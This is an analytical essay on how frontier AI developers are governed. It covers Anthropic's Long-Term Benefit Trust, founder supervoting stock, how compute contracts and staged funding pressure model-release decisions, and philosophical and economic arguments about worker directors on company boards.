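Before Anthropic had any public shareholders, people outside the company were already arguing that its Long-Term Benefit Trust might be weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed to a clause that lets a supermajority of stockholders (well over half) change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. If a few large investors held enough stock to form that supermajority, the trustees could use their authority only as long as those investors allowed it. The essay also objected that the company had not explained the terms fully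 enough for outsiders to judge them.

An investor could have exploited such a clause by buying enough shares to reach the threshold, removing the trust's powers, installing managers who cared only about profit, and selling when the price rose. The trust would then have failed in the situation Anthropic created it for.

The trust's legal designers had explained the clause in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They called it a failsafe, since trustees can be foolish or captured too, and without some such rule nobody could correct them. The required supermajority was to grow over time, making the trust harder to overrule as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. The designers described the whole arrangement as a modest experiment.

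*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's earlier charter, found more protection than critics had expected. Changing the charter's provisions on the trust required the approval of 75% of the directors and a large stockholder vote. On a board of seven, that meant six directors, so once the trust had elected four, any two of them could block a change. But the analysis warned that these protections might not cover the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published and which could contain an easier way to make changes.

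It is not clear which of these terms survived the listing. Either way, Class F changes who could use a stockholder failsafe. No outside investor can get more than 49.9% of the votes on general matters. If the failsafe counts votes the same way, outsiders can never use it without the founders, who start with about 61%. If the threshold were 80%, for example, the founders would need about half of everyone else's votes. Class F would then protect the trust much better from a hostile buyer than from the founders, who run the company the trust is supposed to oversee. Thezvi similarly concludes that founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

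Thezvi also doubts that the trustees would oppose the company on the right issues. He sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and expects it to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. Trustees may be good at noticing conflicts of interest or a badly run board but still accept the company's judgement that a model is safe.

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer was reassuring for people who feared a board that intervenes too readily, but less so for anyone who hopes the trust's directors would remove a chief executive if they had to.

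Another provision covers the trust losing its share altogether. If Class T stock went to someone who did not care about Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's rules on its public benefit purpose. But those rules require them to balance several interests, and a board that wanted to release a model could usually find a public benefit in doing so.

### Why the founders kept control, and what investors object to

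Anthropic considers its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes would help protect them from outside shareholder pressure, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes. If a listed company holds back a profitable model, its share price may fall and angry investors may try to replace its directors, which they cannot do with Class F in place. Anthropic has warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the business and the value of their stock.

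Nothing obliges the founders to use this freedom for safety. If they released a model too early, the same votes would protect them just as well from shareholders who objected.

Shareholder advocates have complained about unequal votes for more than a century. Their main argument is that people who control a company without owning much of it bear only a small part of the cost of their mistakes. Anthropic's version is unusually open to this objection. At Meta, Zuckerberg loses votes if he sells enough of his ten-vote shares. The voting power of Anthropic's founders does not depend on their economic stake, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports from CNBC's account of the prospectus. The co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. If they did so from their present holdings, they would own under 5% of Class A between them and would still direct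 50.1% of the votes. (Some of them might keep votes on donated stock as well. Dario Amodei holds permanent proxies over 4.6 million shares in charitable funds.)

The promise cuts both ways, because founders who have given away most of their stock also have less to gain from a reckless launch.

Investors who accept temporary founder control usually want to know when it will end. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds, asks companies to end unequal voting within seven years of listing. Anthropic's founders could keep their unequal voting rights for decades, as long as three of them stay eligible.

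Outside shareholders sometimes press for safety over profit. The Straits Times reports that activist investors tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, where Zuckerberg's votes could defeat them. Meta resisted, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. Shareholders who brought a similar complaint to Anthropic would need to convince four of the founders, or at least enough to produce a deadlock.

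Research on companies with two classes of stock does not settle the argument. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) found that founders more often serve as chief executives and directors at these companies, but found no evidence that their chief executives stay in office longer. It found the evidence inconclusive on whether the extra class adds to a company's value, and suggested that researchers had paid too much attention to entrenched founders and too little to what founders want to build. Anthropic's case for founder control rests largely on protecting people who own no shares, and research on company value would reveal little about harm to them.

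## What investors and compute suppliers control

Investors and compute suppliers can influence what a developer releases without electing any of its directors. A developer needs money and chips years before it knows how well a model will sell, and it makes promises to get them. By the time the board considers a release, those promises may have made launching much cheaper than waiting.

### How a contract can influence a release

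Under staged funding, an investor pledges a large sum but pays it in instalments, each one due when the developer reaches a target. If the target is revenue, a late launch can cost the company its next instalment. A consent right lets an investor block certain actions, such as a merger or an issue of new stock, however few votes the investor has. Investors rarely ask for a veto over product launches, but a company that needs an investor's permission to raise money has a reason to keep that investor happy.

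Exclusivity terms stop a developer from buying capacity from other suppliers or selling through them. Revenue sharing gives a partner part of the developer's sales, so the partner loses income when a release is delayed. A minimum purchase commitment makes the developer pay for an agreed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. Suppliers have some power even without these terms, because they decide which customers wait when chips are short, and their own AI teams may be competing for the same chips.

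### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. Its stake of about 27% was worth roughly $135 billion in November 2025, according to the Croatian news report *Novi moćan AI savez* from tportal. Microsoft cannot appoint OpenAI's directors, but its contractual rights meant that OpenAI needed its agreement to reorganise in 2025, and the two companies negotiated for months.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced the result that October. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, though the announcement gave no time period. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts. It kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, as well as a share of OpenAI's revenue. Azure also remained the only cloud through which other businesses could build OpenAI's models into their own software.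 The two companies have renegotiated several times, so some of these terms have probably changed since.

The revenue share and Azure's exclusivity were to end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board could previously decide on its own whether that had happened, but under the 2025 agreement a panel of independent experts has to confirm it. Because this change was made in a contract with an investor, a worker director who joined the board later could not have voted to reverse it.

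Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models also means that it can deploy a model before OpenAI does. In February 2023 Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, five weeks before OpenAI released the model itself. A director who waited to vote on OpenAI's launch would have voted after the model's first large deployment.

Microsoft also competes with OpenAI. It trains its own models, sells AI assistants to the same businesses, and agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic. It can pressure OpenAI's board in other ways, as it did in November 2023 by offering jobs to Sam Altman and any staff who followed him.

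### Amazon and Google with Anthropic

Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic after the November 2026 listing and Google owned 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both hold Class N stock, which has no general vote. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon has no board seat and cannot send an observer.

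Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for stock. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8% (Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026)), but a cap that Amazon has chosen not to waive limits its ownership to 12%. Amazon can still own 14.7%, probably because the cap counts employee options and other shares that Anthropic has not yet issued, which makes every holding a smaller percentage.

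The computing contracts are much larger than the investments. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the latest contract minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes the cancellation terms, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives the totals for Broadcom and SpaceX.

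| Supplier | Commitment | Length | If Anthropic wants less | Rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | To 2033 | It pays the shortfall | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | To April 2036 | It pays the shortfall | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | To 2033 | It can cancel only for a serious breach by Microsoft | Yes |
| Broadcom | $161.2bn of equipment leases | Mostly five-year leases | Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults | No |
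| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | To 2029 | It can mostly cancel on 90 days' notice | Yes |

Including smaller contracts, Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It does not owe all of this now. Sean points out that Anthropic pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, so a supplier that finishes a data centre late is paid late.

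The same companies also fund Anthropic in stages. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google pledged up to $40 billion in April 2026, but that $30 billion of it depended on milestones. The contracts published with the prospectus let Google make the $30 billion depend on revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether delaying one model by a few months would put the money at risk, though a director could ask to see the targets.

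Some of the funding can only be spent with the supplier that provides it. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic as rent for chips, and the agreement rules out paying any of that funding in cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, rising to 13% for notes issued during a period of breach. Anthropic can get chips without paying for them immediately, but it owes more later, when it will need the revenue from the models it has trained on them.

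The three cloud companies also sell Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Sales through them made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and had grown to 48% by the first six months of 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) cites a Reuters estimate that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales they made in 2025. Anthropic has warned investors that these companies can see its prices and might favour their own models. But because Anthropic sells through all three clouds, none of them has the kind of exclusivity Microsoft had over OpenAI.

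### Nvidia as investor and chip supplier

Nvidia usually sells its chips to cloud companies, which rent them to developers. Microsoft's November 2025 agreement to supply Anthropic included up to a gigawatt of capacity on Nvidia systems, and Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion at the same time (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*). A year later, Nvidia committed $10 billion to the sale of non-voting stock that accompanied Anthropic's listing. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, calculates that up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals rely on Nvidia's chips.

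In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. The letter was not a binding contract, but the plan gave OpenAI a financial incentive to use more Nvidia chips.

Nvidia has less reason than Google or Microsoft to favour one developer, since Rijo lists no Nvidia frontier model that competes with Claude. It does well when all developers keep buying its chips, so it mostly influences how fast the whole industry builds. In a shortage, it could also affect which developer gets new chips first. Google's and Amazon's own chips give Anthropic some protection from this.

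### The cost of a six-month delay

In an invented example, a developer owes $20 billion a year for computing capacity and has $10 billion a year in other costs. Its existing models bring in $28 billion a year, and it expects a new model to bring in $6 billion, spread evenly over its first six months. A supplier has promised to buy $4 billion of the developer's stock if total revenue over those six months reaches $18 billion. A worker director is worried by the new model's test results and proposes waiting six months to release it.

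| Over six months, in $bn (illustrative) | Launch now | Delay, with fixed computing payments | Delay, if the company can return unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from existing models | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Revenue from the new model | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing capacity | −10 | −10 | −7 |
| Other costs | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| **Surplus or loss** | **5** | **−1** | **2** |
| Supplier's investment | 4 | 0 | 0 |
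| **Change in cash** | **9** | **−1** | **2** |

The last column assumes that the new model would have used 30% of the capacity. If the company could return that share, waiting would reduce the surplus by $3 billion. With fixed payments, waiting costs $6 billion. The loss of the $4 billion investment is different because the company keeps the stock it would have sold, but it still has to find the cash elsewhere.

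Now suppose the company has $4 billion in the bank and its lenders require it to keep at least that much. A delay would leave it with $3 billion, in breach of its loan terms, and the finance chief could truthfully tell the board that the company cannot afford to wait. The board would have ruled out a safety delay, without any director voting against one, when it approved the computing contract perhaps two years earlier, before the model existed.

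The directors could still release the model to a few customers, raise more money, or ask the supplier for extra time, though the supplier might want cheaper stock or early access to the model in return. They could also wait two months. The new model would then earn $4 billion in the remaining four months, just enough to bring total revenue to $18 billion and secure the supplier's investment. The directors would therefore be strongly tempted to choose a two-month safety review, even if the problem took five months to fix.

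The table probably overstates the waste, because a developer can put spare chips to other uses. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in early 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic also had more demand than it could serve, so it could have used capacity intended for a delayed model to sell more access to its existing ones. But the table leaves out customers who switch to a competitor during the delay and never come back.

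Anthropic had enough money to wait, at least for now. At the end of September 2026 it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the listing was expected to raise about $79.4 billion more. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and said that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure".

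That promise will become more expensive to keep. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, about one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic is relying on rapid growth to cover the difference. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amodei has said misjudging that growth by a single year could bankrupt the company. A board facing the same safety problem in 2029 may be far less able to wait.

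### Do the owners of compute hold the real power?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI concentrates power in the few firms that control computing, data, talent and the routes to customers. It pointed out that even the best-known challengers had backing from one of these firms, OpenAI from Microsoft and Anthropic from Amazon. If that is right, a worker director would have a vote at Anthropic, but other companies would already have limited its most important choices.

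The claim is true almost by definition for Google, since the same group owns the data centres and develops Gemini. It is harder to judge for OpenAI and Anthropic.

One reply is that suppliers depend on their customers. The financial newsletter *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier's revenue. The contract was worth 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Alphabet, but 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX. By that measure, Broadcom and SpaceX depend heavily on Anthropic, while the three cloud companies could manage without it. But Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum it will receive from the computing contract, so depriving Anthropic of chips would reduce Amazon's own wealth.

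I think this makes outright sabotage unlikely.

Amazon gains when Anthropic's sales grow, so it has no obvious reason to welcome a long safety review.

Developers also spread their work across suppliers. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and its software can move work between them. It is also developing Anthropic Direct, a plan to lease capacity in data centres that other firms run for it, so that it relies less on suppliers that compete with it (UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*). This gives Anthropic more bargaining power than a company with one cloud provider. But it has told investors that moving work elsewhere would be costly and slow, and in a shortage other suppliers may have no capacity to spare. Leasing directly also commits it to fixed payments, so a delay would still be expensive.

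A supplier's power to withdraw capacity depends on the contract. Anthropic has warned that it would suffer if suppliers cut off its compute or raised the price, but long contracts protect it from this, though they also bind it. The SpaceX deal may offer less protection, because most of it can be cancelled on 90 days' notice, according to CNA. If SpaceX can cancel too, and not only Anthropic, it could take back the chips for its own Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's, although it would then lose its largest source of income.

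Amazon and Google cannot elect or dismiss Anthropic's directors because their stock is non-voting. No compute supplier is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer to force or prevent a release, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite its large commitments to suppliers. The evidence supports a narrower claim than AI Now's: suppliers have a lot of influence over how fast a developer must grow but much less over whether it releases a particular model.

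### Supplier contracts that a worker director could affect

A worker director who joined Anthropic's board in 2027 could do little about contracts the company had already signed. She would have more influence over new ones if they came to the board before the company was bound by them. Boards often approve very large contracts already, but a company could explicitly require board approval for, say, any computing commitment above $5 billion or longer than three years.

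The rule would need to cover contracts based on their size or length. Companies commonly have special procedures for deals with major shareholders, but these may not cover the most important suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's largest relationships were not in the related-party sections of its prospectus, because the disclosure rules are based on voting stock and these investors hold non-voting stock.

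The most useful thing a worker director could ask for is probably a right to postpone deliveries, or to rent unused capacity to someone else, if directors delay a model for safety reasons. Suppliers would charge for this, since they have to pay for their data centres in the meantime. In the invented example, a right to return capacity saves $3 billion during a six-month delay. If the board thought there was a one in ten chance of such a delay, the right would be worth about $300 million, and more if it kept the company from breaching the terms of its loans.

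The director could oppose revenue targets in funding agreements, or ask for a clause that extends the deadline when a safety review delays a launch. As of mid-2026, Anthropic could still draw up to $77 billion in notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. The board could require its approval before executives drew large amounts. The SpaceX contract is easier to reopen than most because it has a short notice period.

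Contracts that let a partner use or resell a model need a different safeguard. A worker director at OpenAI could propose a contract term that bars partners from deploying a new model until OpenAI has completed its own approval process. This would prevent a repeat of GPT-4's early appearance in Bing. A similar term could let a developer refuse particular customers, including militaries, when a cloud company sells its models.

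All of this would still need a majority of the board, and other directors might reasonably worry that if the company bought chips more slowly, it would lose scarce supply to a competitor. But a worker director would be asking them to pay for the option to delay before anyone knew which model might need it. That vote may be easier to win than a vote to hold back a finished product while customers are waiting.

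## The arguments for and against giving workers votes in a firm

American law does not guarantee employees a representative on the board who could, for example, ask it to pay for the option to delay a model. Political philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether employees should have one, mostly with ordinary companies in mind. Frontier AI developers are an awkward case for both sides, because their researchers can easily find other jobs and their products affect many people who will never work there.

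### Dahl's argument from the state to the firm

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, made the best-known case for giving workers votes. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987), he described firms that would belong collectively to the people who work in them, each of whom would have one vote. In a large firm, the members would elect a council, which would hire and dismiss the top executives. When Dahl published an earlier version of the idea, a critic complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that it was hardly radical, since employees would merely take over the shareholders' job of electing directors.

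Dahl gave his fullest argument in a 1985 book, *A Preface to Economic Democracy*. Mayer (2001), in *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy*, sets it out as seven conditions which, if they all hold, give the members of an association a right to equal power in it:

1. The association's decisions bind all its members.
2. The association deliberates before it adopts a rule.
3. Only people who are subject to binding decisions should make them.
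4. Each person's good deserves equal consideration.
5. Each adult member has the right to be the final judge of his or her own interests.
6. The adult members are roughly equally qualified to decide which matters need a binding decision.
7. When people have equally valid claims to something scarce that divides into equal shares, as votes do, each should get an equal share.

Dahl then claimed that all seven conditions hold in firms as well as in states, and concluded that employees have a right to govern their firm democratically. Anyone who denies them that right must either deny it to citizens too or explain which condition does not hold in firms.

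If the argument succeeds, it justifies more than supporters of worker directors usually ask for. The seventh condition requires equal votes, and the third would exclude shareholders who don't work at the company. One seat on a board of seven would give employees only a small part of what Dahl thought they deserved.

Dahl expected critics of the sixth condition to say that ordinary employees can't run a business. He answered that employees only have to know which decisions to make themselves and which to delegate. An Anthropic employee, for example, can choose a sensible director without knowing how to negotiate a chip lease. Dahl added that employees usually know more about their firm than voters know about public affairs, and that employees often lose more than investors when the firm declines, because selling shares is easier than finding a new job.

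Other critics say that workers' votes would violate the owners' property rights. Dahl thought society could redefine those rights. Mayer thinks Dahl didn't need to argue this, because owning a machine gives someone the right to keep others away from it, but not the right to tell them what to do. *Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy, 2014) gives a qualified defence of Dahl's comparison and also addresses the objections about expertise and ownership.

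In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson described employers' power over workers in practice. Stehr (2022) summarizes her account in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*: superiors can rule arbitrarily, they don't answer to their subordinates, and employees have no right to appeal against decisions or even to be heard. In the United States, an employer can sometimes fire a worker for political speech in her free time. Votes are only one possible remedy for this arbitrary power. A right to appeal against orders, or protection for staff who report safety problems, would make a developer's managers less arbitrary without putting an employee on the board.

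*In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (Landemore and Ferreras, 2016) considers six objections to comparing firms with states, including those based on workers' consent, their freedom to leave and their lack of expertise, and finds none convincing. The objections about consent and leaving are the hardest to dismiss in the case of AI researchers.

### Freedom to leave

The most disputed part of Dahl's argument is his claim that a firm's decisions bind its employees as laws bind citizens. A state can imprison people who disobey it, while a firm can only dismiss them. Dahl replied that dismissal takes away someone's livelihood, at least for a time, and that this is severe enough to make a firm's decisions binding.

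The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that someone who could work elsewhere but stays has accepted having no vote, and so suffers no injustice. In his view, good alternatives and democratic rights can substitute for each other. He allowed that workers in an isolated town with one employer might have a claim to votes. Dahl thought many more workers lacked a real choice, because leaving a job is often so hard that staying is compulsory in practice.

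Mayer agrees with Dahl on this point but still rejects his conclusion. Moving to the next town can be easier than changing jobs, yet residents don't lose their right to vote for the local council because they could move. For Mayer, the right to vote depends on how people come under the rules. A state imposes its laws on everyone in its territory without their consent, whereas a firm has to recruit people. Someone who joins a monastery knows that she won't elect her superiors, and nobody wrongs her by holding her to that. An employee can likewise turn down a job that comes without a vote. If poverty leaves people no real choice about which jobs they take, Mayer would give them property or a generous welfare state, not equal power over the firm.

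Mayer's distinction is less convincing when a job changes after someone has accepted it. Stehr points out that an employment contract leaves much of the work unspecified, and the employer fills in the details later. An engineer might join a laboratory that does no military work and find three years later that her manager has assigned her to a surveillance contract. She agreed to take instructions, but she had no say in the policy change that led to this one. She can resign, but then the argument is again about how much she would lose by resigning.

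A leading AI researcher may lose very little by leaving a firm. According to González-Ricoy and Magaña's *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, Dahl accepted in a 2001 reply to Mayer that workplace democracy is more useful to unskilled workers than to highly skilled ones who can move easily and already have influence. By that reasoning, the researchers whose knowledge of the models makes them attractive as directors are among the workers who need votes least, and support staff at the same company need them more.

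González-Ricoy and Magaña would include both. They imagine a wealthy European Union citizen who could move to another member state at no cost. She would still have a fair complaint if her country took away her vote for that reason. Similarly, a company decides what its researchers work on for as long as they stay, however easily they could leave.

Mayer denies that employees have a moral right to equal power, but he thinks a society may still give workers votes if the benefits are large enough. He mentions codetermination as a possible minimum that no employee could bargain away. So even if Dahl's argument fails, there could still be a case for a worker director at a frontier developer, but it would have to rest on what the director would achieve.

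### One chamber for capital and one for labour

Ferreras, a Belgian sociologist, wants every large firm to have two chambers with equal power, one for workers' representatives and one for the board representing the owners. Executives would need a majority in each, so either chamber could veto a decision.

Giving workers their own chamber would give them more power than an equal number of seats on a single board. Suppose that all seven owners' directors support releasing a model, while the seven worker representatives oppose it by four votes to three. The release would pass by ten votes to four on a single board of 14, but it would fail if both chambers had to approve it.

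*Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* identifies two difficulties with the plan. One is gridlock between the chambers. If a frontier developer needed both chambers' approval to release a new model, gridlock would keep the model off the market. But if the model was already on sale and staff wanted to withdraw it, the owners' chamber could block the withdrawal. The other is that good management becomes harder to define once it no longer means serving shareholders. Directors of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic already have this problem.

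### The economic case against worker control

Henry Hansmann, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that worker control is rare largely because it is hard for workers to make decisions together. Nearly all shareholders want their shares to be worth more, but employees differ in pay, age, skills and location, and a decision that helps one department may hurt another. Employees may take a long time to agree, or a faction may impose a bad decision on everyone else. Hansmann thought employee ownership worked best where people do similar jobs, as partners in a law firm do.

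A frontier developer employs people with very different jobs. In a hypothetical example, three groups of staff each hold a third of the votes and must decide what to do with a new model.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Delay | Limited release | Full release |
| Infrastructure engineers | Limited release | Full release | Delay |
| Sales staff | Full release | Delay | Limited release |

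Two groups prefer delay to a limited release, two prefer a limited release to a full one, and two prefer a full release to delay, so every option loses to one of the others. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. For example, if management puts delay against limited release first, delay wins and then loses to full release.

Employees who elect a director avoid much of the difficulty of making decisions as a group, because they don't have to vote on every model. But they still have to choose between candidates, and the winner may speak mainly for one department.

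The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling raised a different problem in 1979. If workers control a firm but lose their claim on its profits when they leave, they will prefer investments that pay off quickly. Suppose a firm can spend $100 million on a project that will return $30 million a year for six years, for a profit of $80 million, ignoring interest. After three years the project will have returned only $90 million, less than it cost, so a worker who expects to leave then has a reason to vote against it and share out the money now. An investor who leaves after three years can sell her shares to someone who will pay for the remaining returns. The same problem could discourage spending on long-term safety research.

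Dahl addressed the related worry that members might refuse to hire because each newcomer would reduce everyone else's share of the earnings. He answered concerns about investment and jobs with the example of Mondragon, a group of worker cooperatives in the Basque Country that invested at nearly four times the average rate for industry in their province between 1971 and 1979. Mondragon is only one group of firms, however, and Dahl attributed much of its success to its having its own bank and management training system.

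Jensen and Meckling's argument is also weaker against a single worker director than against full worker control. Shareholders' representatives would still have most of the votes on investment, and staff at frontier developers often own stock that they can keep after they leave. A review cited by González-Ricoy and Magaña found that worker directors had either no effect or a slightly positive effect on productivity and capital intensity.

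Jensen and Meckling also asked why governments have to impose codetermination by law if it benefits both shareholders and workers. Companies could adopt it voluntarily, and few do. But shareholders may have good reason to refuse an arrangement that would benefit society. If a worker director persuaded a developer to delay a dangerous model, the company would bear the cost of waiting, while much of the benefit would go to people outside it. The rarity of voluntary worker directors is therefore better evidence about their value to shareholders than about their value to the public.

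### When a release affects outsiders more than staff

Philosophers disagree about why anyone deserves a vote in a company. One answer, the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests a decision substantially affects should have a say in it. This principle is a poor argument for giving employees special influence over model releases. If someone uses a new model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may suffer far more than the engineers who trained the model. If a release affects everyone in the world, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees are fewer than one in a million of the people affected. Employees have jobs and shares at stake, but those may give them reasons to want a launch.

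Stehr accepts the principle and agrees that it supports votes for workers. He thinks they have the most obvious claim because a company affects their lives in so many ways, but they have no special status, since companies affect other people too. When a steel factory leaves its gates open to improve ventilation, the noise may seriously disturb neighbours who have no contract with it. Companies also affect customers and competitors through their prices, and people across the world through their emissions. If all of them had votes in each company, normal market competition would end. Stehr treats this as a democratic ideal to be weighed against practicality and efficiency, and suggests that compensation or regulation could sometimes replace votes.

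González-Ricoy and Magaña think the principle includes too many people. Taken literally, it would give Google a vote on Anthropic's prices and releases. They give priority to people under a company's authority. The neighbours of a waste incinerator may breathe the same fumes as its workers, but only the workers take orders from the company. On this view, workers should have votes, and the law should protect everyone else through rules such as pollution limits and product safety standards.

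This division of responsibility depends on governments passing and enforcing adequate laws. Lovely sees AI workers' labour power as a substitute for missing legislation, and so evidently thinks governments have not done this for AI. Governments are also customers of AI developers, and the US Department of Defense is unlikely to regulate its own use of Gemini. Many of the people it might watch or target are foreigners who cannot vote in American elections.

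Mayer argues that police officers have no moral right to choose their chiefs, because law enforcement belongs to the public, and officers share in that choice only as citizens. His example is awkward for supporters of worker control at frontier developers, since a decision to release a model that could cause mass harm looks more like policing than like setting shift patterns. Staff may still deserve a say because they know the model well, but that knowledge is a reason to consult them, and perhaps to elect one of them, and doesn't give them a right to decide for everyone else.

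### Worker, public and trustee seats compared

A developer could reserve a board seat for an employee, for a member of the public, or for an independent trustee whose job is to protect people outside the company.

| Seat | Who chooses the director | Link to the people a release affects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Employees | Represents a tiny fraction of them | Outsiders cannot remove the director |
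| Public | A council that includes members of the public | Can represent a cross-section of them | Depends on the company for information |
| Trustee | Usually other trustees | Acts for them without their vote | They have little means of holding the trustee to account |

The Collective Intelligence Project would combine several of these approaches. It suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could set up worker-run committees with more say over decisions usually left to management. It wants as many kinds of staff as possible to take part, from elite engineers to quality assurance and support workers. That would make the worker seat more representative of the company, though not of the public.

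The project's proposed council of experts and members of the public would have a changing membership, and its decisions could be binding or advisory. It might work under a contract with the company, as Meta's Oversight Board does, instead of holding a board seat. The project points to Belgium's permanent citizens' council as evidence that such bodies can be effective and popular. Such a council has the best claim under the all-affected principle, but someone would have to decide which public it represents. Drawing members only from the United States would leave out most of the people a model might harm, and drawing them from the developer's customers would leave out people who are affected without using the model.

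New members would also need help to understand the tests. The project separately suggests evaluation juries of specialists, who would score how serious a test result is and judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. A jury could give a public director an opinion that doesn't come from the company's executives, though it would add expertise rather than representation.

A trustee can act for people who have no practical way to vote, including foreigners and future generations, but it is hard to make sure that she does. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter that predates Anthropic's listing, explains the problem at the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists for a purpose and so has no named beneficiaries who could sue the trustees. Anthropic's legal advisers say the company could sue them, as could groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long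 enough. Stockholders might well sue trustees for damaging the company, but they would have little reason to sue them for allowing a profitable but unsafe release. The public also has no vote on trustees, whereas a worker director has to answer to voters, even if they are the wrong voters for this decision.

A board can have worker, public and trustee seats at the same time. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that a purpose trust, which holds power over a company to protect its mission, could also give employees seats on the board. But on a board of seven, a worker director, a public director and a trustee who all agreed would still need a fourth vote to stop a release.

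The project also suggests a golden share, which would let an outside organisation stop the company from violating its mission in specified ways. A developer could give one to a public council. The council could then block a release that broke an agreed safety rule, even if the directors disagreed, but it would have no say in pay or office rules. Employees could elect a director to deal with the company's other business.

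Stehr considers a similar way of dividing up votes. He asks why a car manufacturer's workers elsewhere should vote on shifts at its Hungarian factory, and suggests that each decision could have its own electorate. But someone still has to decide who votes on what. If a developer's executives could decide what counts as a release, they might let thousands of staff use a new model for months, and supply it to a few large customers as a "trial", before the public council could vote on it.

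## How a worker-elected seat turns into influence

Even if executives cannot avoid a board vote by redefining a decision, a worker director can still lose her influence over it. Management may have picked the candidates for her seat, her board papers may arrive late, a committee may settle the matter without her, or the other directors may outvote her. European laws deal with each of these problems in different ways.

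### Elections and nominations

Germany's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board of most companies with more than 2,000 staff. Every employee aged 18 or over can vote. In companies with more than 8,000 staff, employees normally elect delegates, roughly one for every 90 voters, who then choose the directors. Smaller companies normally hold a direct vote instead.

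Under this law, a company of Anthropic's size, with about 5,300 staff, would have 12 directors, six of them representing employees. Ordinary employees would fill three of those six seats, and candidates nominated by trade unions would fill two. The last would go to a senior manager, whom all staff would choose from candidates nominated by the senior managers. If that manager sided with the shareholders' directors, they would win by seven votes to five.

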